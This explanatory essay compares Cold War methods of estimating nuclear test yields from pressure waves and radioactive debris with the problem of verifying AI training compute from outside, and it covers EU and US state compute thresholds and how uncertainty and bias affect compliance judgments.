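# Verifying the size of AI training runs from outside: what nuclear test monitoring shows

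## What has to be measured: explosive yield and training compute

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union remotely estimated the size of each other's nuclear explosions from pressure waves in the air, radioactive debris and vibrations in the ground, to judge whether the other side was honouring its treaties. Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar measuring problem. The European Union and three American states have attached legal duties to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, and researchers have proposed agreements between states that would need the same kind of checking. A developer can read the amount from its own records, but anyone without them has to estimate it from evidence such as heat, cooling equipment, electrical load and the finished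 model.

### Yield and the test ban treaties

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, measured in kilotons (kt). A kiloton was originally the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT and is now defined as 10^12 calories, or about 4.2 × 10^12 joules. A megaton (Mt) is a thousand kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

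Governments first wanted limits on testing because of fallout. In 1954 an American device tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific yielded 15 Mt, more than twice what its designers expected, and its fallout gave 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing the same year. Governments also had a military reason to want limits, because a state that gives up some freedom to develop warheads gains the same restriction on its rival. The value of that bargain to the state depends on how confident it is that the rival complies.

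Negotiations opened in Geneva in October 1958, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union ended the pause on 1 September 1961 with a series of atmospheric tests in Kazakhstan and over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. At the end of October it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, Tsar Bomba, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* puts at about 50 Mt. The United States resumed underground tests in Nevada within weeks, and atmospheric tests in April 1962 with Operation Dominic. Aircraft dropped bombs near Christmas Island and Johnston Island in the Pacific, and rockets carried a few warheads to high altitude. A second Soviet series ran from August 1962 to the end of the year. These tests gave monitoring agencies dozens of large atmospheric explosions to practise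 on, with waves and debris that crossed borders.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963, forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban applied whatever the size of the explosion, so an observer could establish a violation by detecting an explosion in one of those places and showing that it was nuclear. Testing moved underground, and on 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground weapon tests above 150 kt from 31 March 1976. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Compliance now depended on yield. Ratification came only in December 1990, after years of dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit, though both governments considered themselves bound in the meantime.

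### Training compute

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and training compute is the total FLOP that went into training that model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it normally adds nothing to the total.

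What counts as training compute is less clear than what counts as yield. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then adjust it with selected examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, counts any computation that directly updates the model, including reinforcement learning. For the most capable models, it also counts computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the computation used to train the auxiliary model that awards the scores or any older model that the new one learns to imitate. Two developers in identical buildings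 could therefore do the same amount of computing, with the same reading on a power meter outside, and correctly report different totals.

The Commission describes two ways of doing the sum. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

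The other method starts from the model, and works for large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every part of the model processes every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it processes in training. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

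Even with its own logs to hand, a developer need only get within 30% of the right figure under the guidelines.

### Compute thresholds in law

A developer that crosses one of the compute thresholds in force today takes on duties, but crossing it is not itself prohibited. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can forecast how much compute it will use before training begins.

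The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published by the Commission, says that a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Only computation that directly updates the model counts towards this lower threshold. The provider of such a model must supply, among other things, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, but may argue that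 its model does not belong in the class. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. New York legislators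 amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which is required from January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

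The right level for these thresholds is disputed. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not promised to revise the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The official text still used 10^25 in late July. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a federal threshold of the same size under discussion in the United States. He said it would burden smaller developers because leading models take about 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, December 2026). A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Article 51 names algorithmic improvement as a ground for changing the EU's threshold. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the choice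 of threshold from the question of verification, because a state could verify perfectly that a model took fewer than X operations even if X was the wrong limit.

All these laws start from a figure that the developer calculates itself. That may be enough for a company that a regulator can fine, but rival states have less reason to accept each other's figures.

### Four tasks

Checking a limit on size takes four steps. First, the observer detects that something happened and finds out where. With explosions this was often the easy part. In July 1985, a group of seismometers in Norway picked up a Soviet test of only 0.25 kt from 3,800 km away. Second, the observer identifies the event, which for underground tests meant telling a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a quarry blast. Third, the observer estimates the size. Fourth, somebody judges whether the estimate amounts to a violation.

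For AI, detection means finding a data centre with enough chips, identification means distinguishing a training run from inference or non-AI work, and estimation means working out how many FLOP a particular run used. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. An analyst might know a site's power supply to within a few per cent without knowing what the chips are being used for.

Judging compliance is partly political. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a treaty that requires each party to stay on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop anyone from crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far side. Similarly, how accurate a treaty's measurements must be depends on the consequences of being caught and what a party would gain by cheating. People who disagree about those things will disagree about whether a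 treaty is verifiable, even if they have the same measurements.

### Random error, bias and the factor of uncertainty

Every estimate of size is subject to random error, which makes some measurements too high and others too low, and to bias, which shifts all of them in the same direction. Seismologists express the overall uncertainty as a factor. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by this factor gives a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 cases.

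If a yield estimate of 150 kt has a factor of uncertainty of 2, the true yield probably lies between 75 and 300 kt. More measurements narrow this range if the error is purely random. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, three independent methods that each have a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.5, which puts the yield between 100 and 225 kt. But if the rock under the test site carries seismic waves unusually well, so that all three methods read 25% too high, a test of 120 kt will come out at around 150 kt however many readings the analyst averages. To correct this, the analyst calibrates the method by applying it to an explosion whose yield is known independently, finds the 25% error, and adjusts later estimates for it.

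Random error and bias also affect judgments of compliance differently. A state that tests at exactly 150 kt will appear to exceed the limit about half the time through random error alone, so a few estimates above the limit prove little. Random error also gives a state little cover for cheating, because the state cannot know in advance which way the error will fall, and each further test above the limit raises the chance that at least one will look like a plain violation. An uncorrected bias can make a compliant state appear to violate the limit repeatedly, or hide repeated violations that did occur.

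The same arithmetic applies to training compute. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2, an outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ranges from 6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it is unclear from this estimate whether the law applies to the model.

### A sudden release and a slow one

A nuclear weapon releases nearly all its energy into the surrounding air, water or rock within about a millionth of a second. The resulting shock stands out from the background and comes from that one event. Yield is an amount of energy, and the shock wave carries part of that energy, so measuring the wave gives direct evidence of the quantity the treaty limits.

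A large training run uses an amount of energy comparable to that of a nuclear explosion. By the Commission's hardware formula, 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 50% utilisation takes about 56 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, roughly the maximum for Nvidia's own eight-chip machines, the run consumes about 73 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as a 60 kt explosion releases. But a run on 26,000 chips would spread that energy over 90 days, drawing a steady 34 megawatts, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. Baker and colleagues similarly define large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months.

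The same building may be answering users' requests, running experiments or training a second model during those 90 days, and its heat and electricity bill reflect only the total. The amount of computation per joule also varies, because newer chips perform more operations per joule and chips waiting for data draw power without computing anything. To estimate one model's training compute from the building's power use, an observer has to know when the run began and ended, how many chips took part, which chips they were and how heavily they were used.

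## Pressure waves in the air: sizing the tests of 1961 and 1962

An explosion in the atmosphere sends out a pressure wave that can travel thousands of kilometres. By the 1950s, American stations as far apart as Japan, Alaska and Greenland were recording these waves from American tests of known yield, so analysts could calibrate their readings before applying them to Soviet tests. The wave's strength and the length of each cycle both depend on the explosion's yield. Wind and temperature along the route distort the strength badly, but they distort the cycle length less.

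### From fireball to microbarograph

The explosion heats a ball of air, which expands faster than sound and drives a shock front ahead of it. The front weakens as it spreads until it becomes an ordinary sound wave, with a rise in pressure followed by a longer dip below normal. A bigger explosion pushes the air for longer, so the wave has a longer period (the time from one crest to the next). The volume of air that a blast can compress to a given degree is proportional to the yield, so the radius of that volume, and the time the blast takes to cross it, grow with the cube root of the yield. By this reasoning, a thousand times the yield should give ten times the period.

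Air absorbs rapid vibrations but lets slow ones through, so the sound that reaches a distant station is infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Its period is about 6 seconds for an explosion of about 1 kt and more than a minute for one of 10 Mt.

The wave travels so far because the atmosphere keeps bending it back to the ground. The speed of sound in metres per second is about 20 times the square root of the absolute temperature, a formula that McKisic (1997) derives from the gas laws in *Infrasound and the Infrasonic Monitoring of Atmospheric Nuclear Explosions*. The formula gives 340 m/s in mild air at the ground and about 295 m/s in the cold air some 15 km up. Above that, ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air, and by 50 km the speed is back to roughly 330 m/s. Sound bends away from faster air, so a rising wave turns back once it meets air in which it would travel faster than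 at the ground. The air at 50 km is not quite warm enough for this, but a wind blowing the same way as the wave makes up the difference. The wave then comes down, reflects off the ground and repeats the trip. A wave heading into the wind loses much of its energy to greater heights.

Large explosions also produce a Lamb wave, a slow pulse that travels along the ground through the lowest layers of the air. A sample record in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) shows it arriving before the main acoustic signal.

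Stations record these pressure waves with microbarographs, barometers that measure small, quick changes in pressure. Wind gusts also change the pressure, but each affects only a small area. Engineers therefore connect the instrument to pipes with openings spread over a wider area, so that the gusts partly cancel while the long wave presses on every opening at once. Stevens, Adams and colleagues (2006) simulated six pipe layouts in *Infrasound Modeling Using Soviet Explosion Data and Instrument Design Criteria* and found that the widest, 70 metres across, suppressed the most noise.

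### Yield from the period

American analysts preferred to estimate yield from the period, because the strength of the signal varied too much with the weather. After a series of Nevada tests in early 1955 they revised their method, and the U.S. Air Force's *Revised Acoustic Signal Period vs. Yield Data* (1956) sets out the result. At each station the analysts measured the period at the point where the wave swung most widely. They then averaged the stations for each explosion, leaving out the upwind ones in summer and winter, and fitted a single curve to the American tests:

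log Y = −3.14049 + 3.85977 log T

Y is the yield in kilotons, T is the average period in seconds, and the logarithms are to base 10. The equation is roughly equivalent to Y = 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ × T^3.9.

Ivy Mike, the American thermonuclear test of 1952 in the Pacific, shows how the formula works. Nine stations gave an average period of 68 seconds. The logarithm of 68 is 1.8325. Multiplying that by 3.85977 and subtracting 3.140 gives 3.933, which is the logarithm of about 8,560. The estimated yield is therefore about 8,560 kilotons, or 8.6 Mt, while the Air Force at the time listed it as 12 Mt.

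Since yield rises with nearly the fourth power of the period, a small error in measuring the period causes a large error in the estimated yield. Most of the stations that recorded Ivy Mike measured periods between 63 and 70 seconds, but one measured 85. On its own, a period of 63 seconds would have implied a yield of 6.4 Mt, and 85 seconds about 20 Mt.

The Air Force put the standard error at 0.28 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.9. Two standard errors cover about 95% of cases, which makes the factor of uncertainty about 3.6. An estimate of 100 kt therefore meant that the true yield was probably between 28 and 360 kt. The curve fit large explosions better, with every test above 500 kt falling within one standard error of it.

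The formula was accurate for some tests. It gave 32 kt for a test that the Air Force listed at 32 kt, and just under 600 kt for one listed at 550 kt. For others its estimate was roughly double the listed yield, with 110 kt for a 65 kt test and 60 kt for a 26 kt test. Below about 5 kt its estimates were consistently too low. Two Nevada tests of 3.1 kt took place eight days apart, one at a few hundred feet and the other at 36,000 feet, and the formula gave 0.75 kt for both, about a quarter of the true yield. It also gave 0.75 kt for two 1.3 kt tests, one on the surface and one 17 feet underground. The analysts concluded that the height of the explosion made no visible difference. The agreement within each pair also shows that the error was a bias, which more stations would not have removed. A curve with a third power, as the theory predicts, fitted explosions below 100 kt somewhat better. The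 Air Force had previously used two curves but gave them up because it wanted one that covered the whole range.

These comparisons overstate the method's accuracy, because the analysts had fitted the curve to the same tests. They also had little evidence about whether the curve would hold at other sites. The U.S. Air Force saw no obvious difference between Nevada and the Pacific, but nearly all the Nevada tests were small and nearly all the Pacific ones large, so few yields could be compared across the two sites. It also knew of no theoretical reason for a fourth power. Part of the difficulty may be that the atmosphere itself shapes the wave. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 58 Mt explosion acts on the air for only about 13 seconds, far less than the period of the wave that arrives.

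### Yield from strength and distance

Soviet stations were recording the same tests. A Moscow institute, the Institute for the Dynamics of the Geospheres, kept the records and later digitised 220 of them, from 22 tests in 1961. The stations stood between roughly 1,000 and 5,000 km from the explosions. Stevens and colleagues compared the usable records with several published formulas and found the best match with one that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had developed from chemical explosions:

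log p = 3.37 + 0.68 log Y − 1.36 log R

Here p is the peak pressure of the wave in pascals and R is the distance in kilometres. A 50 Mt explosion 5,000 km away should raise the pressure by about 34 pascals, or about 1/3,000 of normal air pressure. One kiloton at the same distance should raise it by 0.02 pascals.

An analyst who has measured p and knows R can correct for the wind and solve the formula for Y. Under the Los Alamos correction, a wave with a 30 m/s stratospheric wind behind it arrives 3.7 times as strong as in still air, so an analyst who ignored the wind would overestimate the yield about sevenfold.

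The Soviet records are a fairer test of the formula than the American comparison of 1956, because the formula was derived from other explosions. Stevens and colleagues list an average wave strength for each test, adjusted for distance but not for wind. For three tests of 250 to 300 kt, the formula converts these averages to yields within about 20% of the true ones. For four tests of 6.6 to 13 kt, each with only one or two usable readings, its results are about four to six times too high. Ten readings of the Lamb wave from the test of 30 October 1961 give 76 Mt, about 50% more than the 50 Mt that Russia now reports.

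A week earlier the Soviet Union had tested a 12.5 Mt device. The Lamb wave from that test gives an estimated yield of 12 Mt, but the ordinary acoustic wave gives only 0.8 Mt, so the estimate depends heavily on which part of the record the analyst measures.

The choice of formula can matter even more. Suppose a station 30 degrees of arc away, about 3,300 km, records a peak of 0.1 pascals. The Los Alamos formula gives a yield of 4.2 kt. A Russian formula for downwind stations gives less than 5 tons, and one based on the theory of the Lamb wave gives 140 kt. Stevens and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to frequency. Records of four explosions at one station showed that the lowest-frequency part of the wave grows almost in proportion to yield, while the higher-frequency part grows roughly as the cube root of yield. A formula that fits one part will therefore give the wrong yield if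 applied to the other.

### American estimates and Russian figures

The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel of weapons scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe, reported in January 1962 on the Soviet tests of the previous autumn. It put the largest at 58 Mt and the second largest at 25 Mt. The Atomic Energy Commission first estimated the largest at 55 to 60 Mt, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) used 60 Mt.

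These numbers test the whole American monitoring system, and how much acoustics contributed to them is unknown. The CIA described its procedure as combining "geophysical yield data" with the analysis of radioactive debris, and gave no breakdown by instrument. Geophysical data could include ground vibrations and radio pulses as well as pressure waves. For the October 1961 test, according to the modelling site HyperScale, the US Air Force also fitted out a KC-135 tanker with optical sensors in five days, just in time to fly near the explosion. Sonicbomb's *Tsar Bomba*, a hobbyist's page, attributes the panel's estimate, which it gives as 57 Mt, to the data from that flight. The panel's own report commends the attempt to collect data from an aircraft, but in connection with how the stages of Soviet bombs worked rather than the yield.

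In 1996, two Russian ministries published a list of Soviet test yields, which *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* by NRDC, an American environmental group, reproduces. For the last days of 1962, these yields can be compared with a table by the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which assessed the military importance of Soviet testing for the White House. The 1961 tests are easy to match because both governments counted two above 10 Mt that year.

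| Date of test | American estimate | Russian figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 1961 | 25 Mt | 12.5 Mt | 2.0 |
| 30 October 1961 | 58 Mt | 50 Mt | 1.2 |
| 23 December 1962 | 1.2 Mt | 0.43 Mt | 2.8 |
| 24 December 1962 | 1.9 Mt | 1.1 Mt | 1.7 |
| 24 December 1962 | 26 Mt | 24.2 Mt | 1.1 |
| 25 December 1962 | 5.8 Mt | 3.1 Mt | 1.9 |

In July 1963 the CIA told the Joint Chiefs that its error was 20 to 30% for yields above 100 kt and 40 to 100% for smaller ones. If the Russian figures are right, all six of these estimates were too high, four of them by more than the CIA's stated error. Less complete evidence from the rest of 1962 also suggests that American estimates were too high. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962) reported at the start of October that the year's largest test so far had reached 30 Mt, but the highest Russian figure for that period is 21.1 Mt. American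 analysts counted six tests above 10 Mt in 1962, compared with four on the Russian list.

Errors that all fall on one side suggest bias more than scatter. American analysts had calibrated on explosions in the Nevada desert and the tropical Pacific, which may have skewed their estimates for these Arctic tests. Caution may also have played a part. The CIA said that its estimates tended to give the Soviets "the maximum capability consistent with the data at hand", although it was discussing the warheads on Soviet missiles. Some of the Russian figures may also be wrong.

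### Two explosions, two minutes apart

Between 18 and 25 December 1962 the Soviet Union hurried through 11 more tests at Novaya Zemlya. On 23 December it fired three within half an hour, the first two only two minutes apart. Gould (1963), in *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense*, forwarded the Bethe panel's account of what the monitoring system detected. Aircraft had collected some fresh debris, but analysts could not separate the first two explosions in either the debris or the acoustic signals. They could estimate only that the two together had probably released a few tens of kilotons at most. The NSAM 205 Committee's table leaves both yields blank.

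The signals overlapped because parts of a pressure wave take different routes through the atmosphere and arrive at different times, so the wave lengthens as it travels. Stevens and colleagues reproduce a Russian rule of thumb that the duration of a downwind signal, in seconds, is 0.05 times the distance in kilometres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. An 8 kt explosion would therefore produce a signal lasting about five minutes at a microbarograph 3,000 km downwind. The second wave would have arrived well before the first had died down.

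NRDC's list gives 8.3 and 2.4 kt for the two small tests that day, about 11 kt together. The American bound was correct, but a single 30 kt bomb would also have satisfied it. Two days later the Soviet Union fired a pair six minutes apart, and this time the analysts estimated the yields separately, at 5.8 Mt for one and "probably" under 40 kt for the other. The Russian yields are 3.1 Mt and 8.5 kt. Computing jobs that overlap in one data centre are also hard to size separately.

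### Light, underwater sound and infrasound today

Light gives a cleaner measure of yield than sound does, if a sensor has a line of sight to the explosion. A nuclear fireball in the lower atmosphere flashes twice. The shock front glows, then blocks the light from the hotter gas behind it, then turns transparent and lets that light through. The time between the flashes increases with yield and is not affected by haze or distance. A photometer called a bhangmeter times the flashes, and by Sonicbomb's account the KC-135 of October 1961 carried one. In 1961, getting a line of sight meant flying an aircraft dangerously close. The CIA expected a satellite system to extend detection into space from late 1963.

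In 1962 the United States also began recording the radio pulse from Soviet explosions at distances of 600 to 1,200 km. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group valued these records mainly as evidence of how the bombs were designed.

Underwater sound added little to the estimates for tests in the air, because little of an air burst's energy enters the sea. It was more useful for detecting underwater explosions, but the United States was poorly equipped to detect them. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs that its hydrophones, or underwater microphones, had a limited range. Seismometers could pick up an underwater explosion of 1 or 2 kt only within about a thousand miles, and no system then in use could show by technical means that the shock came from a bomb rather than an earthquake.

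Infrasound now serves mainly to detect and locate explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 60 infrasound stations, intended to detect a 1 kt explosion anywhere in the world. Stevens and colleagues simulated the network and found that the smallest explosion it should detect ranges from 0.3 to 2 kt depending on the place, with the poorest coverage over open ocean. The treaty's data centre based its infrasound magnitude scale on the Los Alamos formula.

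Researchers still study how to estimate yield from pressure waves, using chemical explosions of known size. In *Infrasound Studies for Yield Estimation of HE Explosions*, Golden, Negraru and colleagues found that the wave's period scaled with the cube root of the yield for charges of up to about 2,500 pounds. For *Characterization of Multi-yield Controlled Chemical Explosions Using Infrasound*, researchers placed about 20 stations around a series of explosions in spring and again in autumn to measure how much the season changes the signal from a known yield.

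## Radioactive debris: what it revealed about a bomb

Pressure waves gave American analysts a rough figure for the energy of a Soviet explosion. Debris that drifted out of Soviet territory gave them evidence about the bomb itself, including whether it used uranium or plutonium, how much of that fuel had split, and whether fusion had added to the blast. Debris alone was a poor guide to yield, because a few particles on a filter do not show how many more went elsewhere.

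### From the filter to a count of atoms

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. Each nucleus breaks into two fragments, usually of unequal mass, so most fragments fall into a lighter and a heavier group, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. The heat vaporises the casing and any fuel that did not split. As the fireball cools, the mixture condenses into fine particles, which the wind carries away.

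American officials described the laboratory procedure in a 1958 handbook for United Nations observers they planned to invite to a Pacific test. The chapter *Radiochemical Determination of Fission Yield* describes how aircraft fly through the cloud with filter papers that collect the particles. Ground crews remove the radioactive papers with remote handling equipment and send them to a laboratory, where chemists dissolve them and take portions of the solution for separate measurements. For a Soviet test, American aircraft had to wait until the wind carried the cloud beyond Soviet borders, so their samples were older and thinner.

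The particles contain dozens of radioactive isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ in mass. Their combined radiation is hard to interpret, so the chemists first separate out one element. The handbook uses molybdenum because about six in every hundred fissions lead to an atom of molybdenum-99. Half of the remaining molybdenum-99 decays every 66 hours. A chemist can use the number of decays per second to calculate how many of these atoms the sample contains, and then use the time since the explosion to calculate how many it contained at the start. Dividing that starting number by 0.06 gives the number of fissions whose products are in the sample. The chemists cannot wait long, because only about a thousandth of the molybdenum-99 remains after four weeks.

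Unspent uranium and plutonium decay far more slowly. Analysts use a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure how much of each isotope is present.

### Ratios and totals

Here is an invented example. A filter from a plutonium bomb reaches the laboratory, and on the fifth day after the explosion its molybdenum-99 undergoes 15 million decays per second. That means about 5 × 10^12 atoms on the fifth day and 1.8 × 10^13 at the moment of the explosion, which corresponds to about 3 × 10^14 fissions. The sample also contains 1.2 × 10^15 plutonium atoms that did not split. The bomb's efficiency, the share of its fuel that split, was therefore

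3 × 10^14 ÷ (3 × 10^14 + 1.2 × 10^15) = 20%

A filter with twice as much dust on it would have given the same 20%, since both counts would have doubled.

The yield is much harder to get from this sample, because the same filter counts fit different yields depending on how much of the debris the filter caught. By the handbook's figures, a kiloton takes 1.45 × 10^23 fissions. If the filter caught one part in 10 billion of the debris, the bomb produced 3 × 10^24 fissions, or about 21 kt. If it caught one part in 5 billion, the yield was only 10 kt, and at one part in 20 billion it was 41 kt.

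The handbook's solution was to place a known quantity of a tracer with the bomb before firing it. The tracer was uranium oxide with some of its uranium-235 removed, packed in containers of about 100 pounds. If it mixes evenly with the fission products,

total fissions = fissions in sample × (tracer at the start ÷ tracer in sample)

Suppose the testers in the invented example had put 100 kg of tracer beside the bomb, and the chemists found 10 micrograms of it on the filter. The filter then holds one ten-billionth of the debris, and the yield is 21 kt. Only the state that fires the bomb can put a tracer beside it.

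An analyst who knew how much plutonium a bomb contained could also work out its yield from the fraction that split. For example, if the bomb contained 6 kg and 20% of it split, about 1.2 kg split in total, which corresponds to a yield of 21 kt. However, a foreign analyst seldom knows how much plutonium the bomb contained.

Even the tracer gives only the energy from fission. Fusion joins light nuclei and leaves no fission fragments, so the planners of the 1958 demonstration meant to measure total yield separately, by filming how fast the fireball grew.

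Other ratios give clues to the bomb's design. The atoms that didn't split show which metal the bomb used, and uranium and plutonium also produce fragments in slightly different proportions. Neutrons from fusion carry much more energy than most neutrons from fission. They split more nuclei into nearly equal halves, producing more of the normally rare fragments of middling mass. They also knock neutrons out of ordinary uranium-238, turning it into uranium-237. An unusually high proportion of either product suggests that fusion took place. Because isotopes decay at different rates, their proportions also show roughly how old the debris is.

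These inferences need corrections. Some elements condense while the fireball is still very hot and others only later, so they end up in different particles, and the heavier particles fall out of the cloud first. This separation, called fractionation, can badly distort the ratio between an early-condensing element and a late one. Neutrons also turn some of the uranium in a bomb's casing into new plutonium, which makes the bomb look less efficient than it was unless the analyst allows for it.

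### The Bethe Panel on the Soviet tests

Hans Bethe's panel had to work backwards from a bomb's debris to its design. An analyst who examines a released AI model for evidence of how its developer made it has to reason in the same way. The declassified copies of the panel's reports give many of its conclusions but leave out the measured ratios.

In October 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group reported that it had debris from 16 tests of fission devices in the 1961 series. The NSAM 205 Committee counted 24 small tests that year, so perhaps a third of them left no usable sample. The laboratory work was also slow. Analysts had not finished studying the 1961 fission devices by the panel's previous meeting, and the panel summarized them about a year after the tests.

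In its preliminary report of January 1962, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group found signs of boosting in more than half of the small tests for which it had debris. A boosted bomb has a little fusion fuel in its core, and the neutrons from that fuel split more of the uranium or plutonium, so a light weapon can have a larger yield. Some of the boosted devices had yielded only a few kilotons, which the panel thought might indicate an interest in battlefield weapons. Most of the unboosted ones closely resembled bombs the Soviet Union had tested in 1957 and 1958.

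One 1961 device used highly enriched uranium (American code name "oralloy"). The panel could identify the fuel but could not tell whether the bomb was a gun design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, or a large sphere that explosives squeeze inward. The two designs can leave similar debris when they use the same metal.

In 1961 Soviet designers put considerable effort into boosting their fission devices and into doing without tampers of tuballoy, or natural uranium. A tamper is a heavy shell that holds the core together slightly longer while it explodes. In 1962 the Soviet Union had tested about 15 fission devices by October, and analysts had debris from about 10. Only two of those showed boosting, and all of them had tuballoy tampers. The published part of the report does not explain the change.

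The panel found thermonuclear bombs, in which a fission explosion sets off a larger fusion stage, harder to analyze. In January 1962 it singled out three tests, of 2.9, 4.6 and 5.1 Mt, whose debris differed markedly from that of other Soviet bombs of similar yield. It judged that three other tests in this range were probably proof tests of devices from 1958. The 25 Mt test presented similar difficulties to the three unusual ones.

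Analysts could estimate a bomb's yield well without being able to work out its design. The American yield estimate for the 26 Mt test of 24 December 1962 was close to the Russian figure. But the bomb had left appreciable amounts of fusion fuel unburned, and the NSAM 205 Committee concluded that it could not be reconstructed precisely. The committee also listed two alternative yields for one smaller test, 750 and 650 kt. For another test both alternatives were 1,200 kt, so the alternatives probably represented rival interpretations of the device, which did not always imply different yields.

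In October 1962 the panel warned that one device might have been much more complex than the fairly simple interpretation that appeared to explain the data. Russia has published few details of the designs, so historians cannot check the panel's conclusions about them as they can check its yield estimates.

### Radiochemistry at an underground test

Radiochemistry can measure yield accurately if the tester cooperates. An underground explosion melts the rock around it, and much of the less volatile debris ends up in the melt, which hardens at the bottom of the cavity. Crews drill down to it and bring up samples. If analysts can also establish what fraction of the debris the samples contain, from a tracer or from the amount of fuel in the bomb, their yield estimate is accurate to about 10%, far better than the acoustic formula of 1956.

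The United States did not routinely use the method on Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1988 that it required access to the test site during the test, and perhaps also potentially sensitive information about the weapon's design. Even with full cooperation, the yield would remain slightly ambiguous. Yield includes only the energy that an explosion releases promptly, and "prompt" had no generally accepted definition. Neutrons from the bomb also release some energy by reacting with the surrounding ground. American and Soviet scientists could therefore have calculated slightly different yields for the same explosion.

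### Leaks from underground tests after 1963

Debris became more important under the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which permits underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible (quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The clause applies to any amount of debris from an explosion of any yield. A monitoring agency therefore had to show that the debris was fresh and which state's explosion had produced it, but it did not need to know what fraction of the debris it had collected.

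A leak from an underground test usually reveals less about the bomb than the cloud from an atmospheric test. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, an explosion in the open air releases all of its radioactive products and a large, early venting releases a noticeable share, but a slow seep releases only the most volatile ones. Xenon gas from a seep can help show that fission took place, but most of the unspent fuel stays in the rock.

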